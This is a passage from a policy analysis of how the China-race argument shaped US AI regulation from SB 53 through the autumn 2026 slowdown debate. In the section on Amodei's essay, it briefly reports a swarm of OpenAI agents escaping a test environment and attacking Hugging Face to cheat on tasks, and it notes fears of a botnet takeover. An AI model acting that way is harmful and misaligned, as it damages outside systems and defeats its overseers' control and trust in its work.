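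A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, also by State Senator Scott Wiener. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's audit or shutdown requirements. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Opponents of SB 1047 defeated a testing and liability bill but did not stop disclosure laws in two of the states that matter most to the industry.

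### The ten-year ban

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. The ban covered many laws unrelated to frontier safety, such as state rules on deepfakes and automated hiring. The House passed the full bill by one vote.

Supporters of preemption relied heavily on the argument about competition with China. Two weeks before the House vote, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, chaired a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Sam Altman testified there that complying with fifty different sets of rules would be very difficult. American Edge, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the AI race. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead", as Transformer reports.

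Senate rules allow only budget matters in such a bill, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. He then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to preserve children's safety rules and her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. They agreed on a five-year version with exemptions, but she withdrew her support within days. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban.

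That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it. The House vote is also a poor measure of support for the ban, because members were voting on an enormous tax and spending package. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had not known the ban was in it.

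The ban's supporters had the White House, a committee chairman and several of the largest companies on their side. They lost because enough Republicans cared more about other issues. Seventeen Republican governors had objected in defense of their states' authority, and 40 attorneys general from both parties had written against the ban. These opponents could object without denying that America was racing China.

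### Senator Murphy's reply

In a 2025 op-ed, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, attacked the argument that regulation would make America lose the AI race to China. Axios reports that he called it a "fraud" perpetuated by companies in pursuit of profit. He wrote that America should want the jobs and political power that come with dominating the market, and American standards in the products people use, but that it would probably get neither if the industry had its way. In his view, Google, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic were mainly racing to beat one another.

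Murphy's evidence came largely from his own meetings. An aide told Axios that he had visited Silicon Valley in March and heard from companies and venture capitalists that everything was worth it to win against China. Such meetings can reveal motives, but not how much a rule would slow anyone down. His better evidence was the change in what executives told him. He wrote that they had embraced regulation in his office and shirked it after Trump returned to power. Altman had recommended licensing in 2023, when China was already a competitor. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 might explain some of the change, but the new administration's hostility to regulation is at least as good an explanation.

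### Do state laws spare Chinese companies?

OpenAI had told the White House that China benefits from state laws because states can enforce them more easily against American companies. Yet Chinese companies also offer their models in California and New York, and the laws there do not exempt foreign companies. New York's law covers frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating in the state. Rules on how people use AI apply regardless of who built it. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, so a Chinese chatbot offering therapy there would break the law just as an American one would. Some state measures single out Chinese products. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025.

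Chinese developers have often been exempt from the frontier laws because they trained their models with too little computing power. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and imposes its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. DeepSeek's published figures imply that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. An American model trained with that much computing power would also be exempt, but in practice a threshold based on computing power mostly affects American companies because they have the most chips.

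OpenAI was right about enforcement. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but it would struggle to collect from a lab in Hangzhou with no American office or assets. If the lab has posted its model for anyone to download, California may have no sales to block. It would be easier to enforce the law against a large Chinese company with American customers, staff and property, such as ByteDance or Alibaba.

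Whether the exemption matters therefore depends on the kind of lead. State laws burden both American and Chinese companies competing for American customers, though unevenly. But a Chinese company competing to build the most capable model can train at home and sell in Asia without complying with California law, while OpenAI cannot realistically abandon its home market. The disadvantage to OpenAI is only as large as the burden of the laws, and publishing a safety framework is a light burden. Preemption would also be an imprecise remedy, since it would free Chinese companies from the same state laws.

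### The defense bill and the executive order

The attempt to override the states resumed within months. House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes (Alvarez 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). The next day, Trump wrote on social media that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" and that otherwise China would easily catch up (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

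Preemption also failed in the defense bill, a natural place to test an argument about national security. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). He added that leaders were still looking at other places.

Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws nine days later. It says the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win, and that excessive state regulation stands in the way. The order makes nearly the whole China-race argument but refers to "adversaries" instead of China. Because a president cannot repeal state laws, Trump turned to federal agencies. The IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains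 steam* describes a draft of the order that called for a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, a Commerce Department review to identify targets, and supporting work by the agencies that regulate communications and trade. The signed order also directed officials to withhold some broadband money from states with laws they considered onerous, and to draft a bill for Congress.

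The White House also pressured individual legislators. Officials pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, to drop an AI transparency bill he had proposed. He campaigned for the state Senate on his defiance and won his race in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

On March 20, 2026, the administration sent Congress its legislative framework and asked for a law by the end of the year. The law firm Proskauer says the framework contains policies the administration considers necessary to maintain American leadership in AI. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the White House wanted Congress to preempt state laws on developers' liability and not to create a new regulatory agency. The tech industry praised the plan, but Bloomberg Government judged that a lack of consensus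 could doom it. Blackburn was already circulating her own 291-page draft.

### The proposals of June 2026

The next serious proposal paired preemption with new federal duties. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks and be audited twice a year.

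Obernolte said the draft would ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). He now used the appeal to leadership to support regulation as well as preemption. But Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labor unions and consumer advocates objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the House received a narrower bipartisan bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, which takes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers from the larger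 draft.

OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), two days before the Obernolte-Trahan draft and a day after a White House order on frontier models. The plan proposes what the company calls "reverse federalism": Congress would adopt the common elements of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, then preempt state laws on the same frontier safety risks. States would keep authority over other subjects, such as child protection and electricity.

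The plan went well beyond the voluntary cooperation OpenAI had offered in 2025. The company accepted yearly independent audits, incident reports and a compulsory federal evaluation of the most capable models before release, and it opposed blanket protection from liability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the AI Safety Institute, would run the evaluations. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline.

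OpenAI also no longer tied preemption to China. It wrote that a single framework would combine "strong safeguards with regulatory certainty", and the passage on state laws does not mention China. Elsewhere in the plan, OpenAI raised international competition when it asked for stronger export controls and when it warned that AI that speeds up its own development would intensify pressure among nations. A company may need the China-race argument less when it offers Congress something in exchange.

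Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critical markup that shares the plan's title, warns that Congress can preempt state laws in a day, while CAISI would need years to develop the tests meant to replace them. In the meantime, companies might be subject to neither. Khan also observes that an evaluator that cannot stop a release and may miss its deadline has only as much influence as its staff and budget allow. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stricter regime, modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

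### Super PACs, advertisements and influencers

While Congress debated these bills, the industry was spending money to shape the next Congress, mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they operate independently of candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and related nonprofits before the 2026 elections.

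Leading the Future, the largest network, began in August 2025 and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025). Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, said that a patchwork of state rules would "slow us in the race against China", in a TechCrunch story republished by BusinessGhana as *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. The head of its advocacy arm, Build American AI, favored preemption even without new federal consumer protections, arguing that existing fraud and product liability law was enough.

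Build American AI's social media campaign began with lifestyle influencers praising American innovation and then turned to China. Marketing agencies offered some influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which draws on a WIRED investigation, says the campaign encouraged influencers to discuss how Chinese progress could threaten American jobs, privacy and national security. Viewers of at least one video could not tell who had paid for it.

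As local opposition to data centers grew in 2026, American Edge extended the argument from laws to data centers. Its chief executive wrote that Beijing "is trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves" (quoted in Capelouto, 2026, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*). Experts told Capelouto that it was far-fetched to think China was meaningfully driving the backlash. Samm Sacks, who studies technology policy in the US and China, thought Chinese state media was probably "riding that wave" of an existing American dispute.

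Advertisements for candidates were usually about subjects other than AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an analysis of more than 300 online video campaigns by the investigative group Bellingcat, found that many never mentioned AI. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate for fighting "against MAGA", while its Republican arm called a Texas candidate, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior". In a television advertisement for Gober, the only allusion to the industry was his support for technology investment to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Leading the Future's strategists apparently thought the phrase "defeat China" would appeal to Republican primary voters in Texas even without any reference to AI.

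The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has $40 million from Anthropic, which barred it from spending the money on elections. A news article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office reports that both networks support some guardrails and differ most on federal preemption.

### What voters say about the trade-off

Gallup and Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Nine percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Majorities of both parties, including 79% of Republicans, wanted to maintain the rules.

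This result weighs against the claim that voters want speed above all, and a sponsor devoted to winning the technological competition had no obvious interest in producing it. But the question did not mention China, so respondents were not weighing safety against losing a race. About four in five also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both safety and a US lead, and respondents did not have to choose between them.

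A mid-2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, came closer to forcing that choice. It asked 1,040 Americans whether they preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" or moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans chose the careful approach. The wording favored that approach by describing it as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents who feared China could choose it for that reason.

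Support for SB 1047 in polls depended heavily on how the question was worded. The AI Policy Institute found majorities of Californians in favor of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favor and 46% against after telling respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. Most people knew little about the bill, so the polls mainly measured reactions to the descriptions they gave.

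For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned 2,000 American adults to read different short texts about an AI arms race, or none. Respondents then rated two statements, one in favor of investing in military AI to avoid falling behind China and the other in favor of cooperating with China even if America lost some of its advantage. On average they weakly agreed with both. Those who had read about the dangers of an arms race favored cooperation significantly more than investment. The study dates from 2018 and concerns military spending, so it doesn't show how voters would judge a safety law today. It suggests that opinion on the race was not firmly fixed and that warnings about the race itself could shift it.

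### The November 2026 midterms

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The most expensive race was a June primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. That same month, OpenAI was recommending the RAISE Act as part of the foundation for federal law, while Leading the Future, its president's super PAC, was working to defeat Bores.

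The networks then retreated. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in such a race was between $4 million and $5 million, depending on the count, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

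White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But much of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry, and the AI groups did not all want the same thing. In Colorado, Public First helped defeat a Republican incumbent, but in Alabama a Republican it had backed in the primary lost in November.

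The results are poor evidence about the China-race argument in particular. Democrats won both houses in a strong year for the party, and most Republicans backed by either network lost. Leading the Future had also put much of its money into safe seats, where a win would have proved little. Data centers, a more local issue, were competing for voters' attention. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over them with helping Democrats, and voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The China-race argument at least failed to protect the industry from that anger.

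Congress had still not passed a preemption law by early December, and California's SB 53 remained in force. The next Congress will be less friendly to preemption. Democrats are preparing many bills on AI and data centers for January, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed guardrails and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. But Trump can veto what Democrats pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will produce a light-touch law. The most likely route to preemption is therefore still a trade like the one Obernolte and Trahan proposed in June, with federal duties for developers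 in exchange for limits on the states.

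## The postponed executive order of May 2026

While Congress was arguing over preemption, the White House drafted its own voluntary measure on frontier models. On May 21, 2026, President Trump called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, telling reporters that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Twelve days later he signed a nearly identical order.

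### From Mythos to a draft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives about the model. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities. The Trump administration had spent its first year dismantling President Biden's AI safety measures, but by early May it was considering a formal government role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

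Officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said on May 6 that companies should release such models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then posted that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Outside the government, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to require testing and government approval.

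People on both sides of this disagreement cited competition with China, so that argument did not settle it. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, describes three camps. David Sacks, who had stepped down as AI czar in March but still advised the president, wanted light regulation so that American companies could compete with China. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, partly to keep China from getting them. Wiles and Bessent took a middle position, favoring a voluntary system.

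The draft followed the middle course. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces its text. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access for up to 90 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model next. The aim was to find and patch vulnerabilities before attackers could use the model. The 90 days ran up to the release to trusted partners, not to the public release as most news reports said, so the public might have waited longer.

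The draft also stated that nothing in this part authorized a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It gave developers no new duty, so it was less restrictive than even disclosure rules. Most of the remaining text directed agencies to strengthen the government's own computer systems.

In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) support the draft order but concede that a company that took part would release its models later than one that did not. They also doubt that the government had enough staff to review every model, since developers had recently released six within three months.

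Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both favored the voluntary system. An unnamed official told Politico that all the companies consulted had agreed to comply, though this does not mean they all wanted the system. Industry representatives had pressed the White House to cut the 90 days to 14, according to Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*.

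### The phone calls

Officials briefed Sacks on the draft that week. He told them he could accept it, though he wanted a shorter window. On Wednesday night, May 20, he began raising objections. The next morning he called Trump without telling White House staff and, in one official's words to Cai and colleagues, "derailed it".

*Silicon override* (2026), a Washington Post story based on anonymous officials, gives the fullest account of what Sacks said. He warned Trump that reviews could slow innovation and make the United States lose the AI race to China. He also said that companies might in practice come to need the government's permission, that reviews could delay minor updates, and that a future administration could abuse the system. The officials who had drafted the order replied that it would not delay minor updates and that future presidents could write their own rules anyway. Some also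 argued that China could use the new models to attack the United States if nobody reviewed them first.

Sacks also told Trump that companies were already cooperating. CSIS notes that most major developers had agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. These agreements make the order look unnecessary, but they also weaken the claim that it would make America lose the race. Both objections to the order can be true only if a 90-day review would have gone well beyond what the companies were already doing.

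The role of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg is much less certain, because only Sacks's call is well established as coming before Trump's decision. The Post reported that the two men spoke to Trump and helped persuade him. Musk replied on X that this was false, that he still did not know what was in the order, and that Trump had called him only after declining to sign. Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterward, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* puts both conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But one of the Post's own sources placed them on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had announced his decision that morning. If so, the two men could have hardened his decision but not caused it.

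In the Oval Office, Trump said he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it", but he did not name them. He said "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* has a longer version of his remarks, in which he then talked about the jobs AI was creating and said the order "could have been a blocker".

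### The order signed on June 2

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order within days. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models were only becoming more powerful. Trump approved a revised text on the night of June 1, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone. He signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the next day without a ceremony.

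| Provision | Draft of May 21 | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary, with a clause ruling out mandatory licensing | Same |
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Models covered | The NSA director decides, using a classified benchmark | Same |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government together | Same |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the head of the institute |
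| Clearinghouse for software flaws | The Treasury sets it up with industry | Same |
| Crimes committed with AI | Prosecutors give priority to existing laws | Same |

Apart from small changes of wording, the two texts differ only in the length of access and the role of the commerce secretary. Some reports credited Sacks with more than these changes. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said he had secured a voluntary framework and pushed for the clause against licensing. Both were already in the draft that Trump refused to sign, so Sacks did not win them by stopping the signing. He may have won them earlier, since Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* indicates that officials had rewritten the draft to forbid mandatory licensing.

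CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes him as calling the 30-day limit "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. He added that participants in the White House discussions had agreed to apply the order only to models with a large jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos. The order does not contain this restriction and leaves the threshold to the NSA, so he may have gained a concession outside the text.

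Observers disagreed about who had won. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR, wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over delay but "lost the war". CSIS concluded that opponents of regulation still dominated policy, because even the original draft had been voluntary. The two judgments start from different baselines. Sacks won a shorter window than the draft had set, but little else. However, the industry had already avoided the compulsory approval that Hassett suggested in early May before Sacks intervened.

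### Tougher controls within weeks

The government soon restricted frontier models far more severely than the draft would have. On June 12 it imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took them off the market. Later that month it pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its newest model to about 20 partners officials had approved. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that executives told Politico this improvised system was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. A software trade association asked for "a formal process".

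Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an order, the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and with no stable rules. They were largely right, though the postponement probably wasn't the cause. The draft gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, so even if Trump had signed it on May 21, they might not have finished until July 20, well after the export controls.

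Officials completed the framework by the August 1 deadline and showed it to companies three days later. They did not plan to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

### How much the China claim did

The evidence linking the China-race argument to this decision is more direct than for California's veto of SB 1047, since Governor Newsom's veto message never mentioned China. Sacks reportedly made the argument to Trump in private, and Trump gave a version of it in public the same day. The argument was used even though the order required nothing of any company, so Sacks had to argue partly from what the order might become.

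Trump's general dislike of regulation is a serious rival explanation for the delay. A source told Axios that Trump delayed the order mainly because he "just hates regulation", and that Sacks hated the order too. That would explain why Trump was easy to persuade, but not the timing, because his staff had already invited executives to watch him sign.

Sacks's personal access to Trump explains the timing better. Sacks, a former official who had the president's telephone number, stopped the order in one morning after several agencies had negotiated it for weeks. Bannon and his allies, who sent a letter, did not get the mandatory testing they asked for. But Wiles and Bessent also had access, and they got their order signed twelve days later. Access determined whose arguments Trump heard last, but it remains unclear which argument persuaded him.

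The evidence for rivalry between companies is thin. One official told Axios that the cause might be "egos in general", since everyone in political tech circles hated one another. A simple commercial motive doesn't fit well, because the order would first have covered the most capable hacking models, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which had built them, supported it. Several people told Politico that Trump delayed partly because leading chief executives could not attend. Their absence could explain moving the ceremony, but not cutting the review period by two-thirds.

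Trump's later decision to sign an order suggests that the China claim was not decisive by itself, since competition with China was the same on June 2 as on May 21. A defender of the argument could reply that a one-month delay does much less harm in a close race than a three-month delay. That fits Sacks's objection about speed, but his worry that a voluntary review would become compulsory applied equally to the order Trump signed. WIRED's sources said Trump approved the new version because he felt enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window. The June controls also suggest that the China claim was not decisive, since fear of losing the race did not stop the administration from holding back American models by force.

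The China claim probably helped Sacks persuade a president who already disliked the idea to postpone the order. It may also have helped him win the shorter window, but ordinary bargaining might have produced that anyway, because companies had been asking for one before the call.

The delay also held up talks with Beijing. Bessent wanted to explore a similar framework for advanced AI with China, according to WIRED, but the administration had to settle its policy at home first. If the talks had led to reviews that both countries could verify, Sacks could no longer have assumed that only American companies would slow down.

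## The calls for a slowdown in autumn 2026

By September 2026, executives who had once warned Washington that a slowdown would help China were asking the government to help bring one about. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed the same day. President Trump rejected the idea within two days because he wanted America to stay ahead of China.

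### The employees' statement

The campaign had begun on July 28, when employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their one request, that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing such research. They wanted governments to have the means to slow development if that became necessary, but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

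*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the text as companies.

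The statement does not name China, but it says that "each company—and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. People who make the China-race argument conclude from this pressure that America should reject limits, while the signatories concluded that America needed limits that would also bind its rivals.

Their employers still made the race argument. A few days before the statement appeared, Anthropic published a position on open models in which, as Willison reports, Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than America's. In August Mark Zuckerberg wrote that any policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk, according to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026). Shortly before that, his chief scientist had asked for the tools to impose such delays.

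### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

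He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law.
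3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify the other's compliance.

Training would continue throughout. The companies would take more time to make each model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

In 2023 Amodei had told senators that a pause would hand power to America's adversaries. In the essay he gave a different reason for his earlier opposition, saying that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

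*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" of American companies over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If the companies slowed by more than that, he argued, projects tied to the party would pull ahead. Those projects would run the risks American companies were trying to avoid and, if they escaped disaster, could dominate democracies militarily. He therefore asked Washington to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centers abroad. He also wanted tighter security at the laboratories and action against unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's outputs.

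These requests and the slowdown fit together. Let *L* be the American lead in months, and *c* the number of months by which the controls set Chinese developers back. On Amodei's rule, the American slowdown *s* must satisfy

*s* ≤ *L* + *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is eight months and the controls add six. American companies could then slow down by up to 14 months. Without the controls, they could slow down by only eight months, less than the year or two Amodei wanted.

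Under this rule, someone can accept every premise about China and still support a limit. If *s* is well below the lead, China is unlikely to overtake America, so a moderate safety benefit is enough to justify the delay. But opponents can reply that the lead is too small to give up any of it. OpenAI had already told the White House in 2025 that the lead was narrowing. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". That is hard to reconcile with slowing down by as much as the lead, unless Chinese developers slow down too.

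Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis said much less than Amodei, and none of them said how China should affect the pace. Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his post, which does not mention China or endorse Amodei's chip controls. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", according to *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026). Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, also promised to let evaluators in.

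### Trump and Bessent

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been making the China-race argument well before the essay appeared. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On September 8 he said at an event hosted by the conservative outlet Breitbart that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) adds that Trump had made similar warnings, aimed mainly at people who wanted to restrict data centers or slow AI down.

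Amodei agreed with Bessent in the essay. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei was trying to persuade officials who already feared losing the race that they could still accept a slower pace.

Trump did not accept the executives' request for a slowdown. Speaking to reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he said that America was leading China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He allowed that "we could put guardrails", but said that "very negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) treats the remarks as a rejection of the request. Some commentators agreed with Trump, including Leavy (2026), who wrote in the UnHerd article *Anthropic’s AI slowdown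 plan is a gift to China* that his instincts were right.

Trump did not answer the argument in the essay. Amodei had proposed slowing down by no more than America's lead over China, while Trump spoke as if any slowdown would give that lead away. His conclusion depended more on his second point, that the dangers would not happen, because a slowdown that prevents nothing has no benefit to weigh against even a tiny risk from China. He gave no evidence for that point, and the agents' attack on Hugging Face had already happened.

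Meanwhile, the administration was preparing to cooperate with Beijing. On September 20, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip controls. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the alert system at the White House later that month, though Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

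Bessent, who had said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, softened his tone over the next weeks. In early October he criticized AI "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). On November 10 he said that the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he still described them as competitors for supremacy. The exchange is consistent with his earlier statement if the testing methods make both countries' models safer without making either's more capable, but it shows that he did not think all safety work gave China an advantage.

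### Alarm, market position or an American lead

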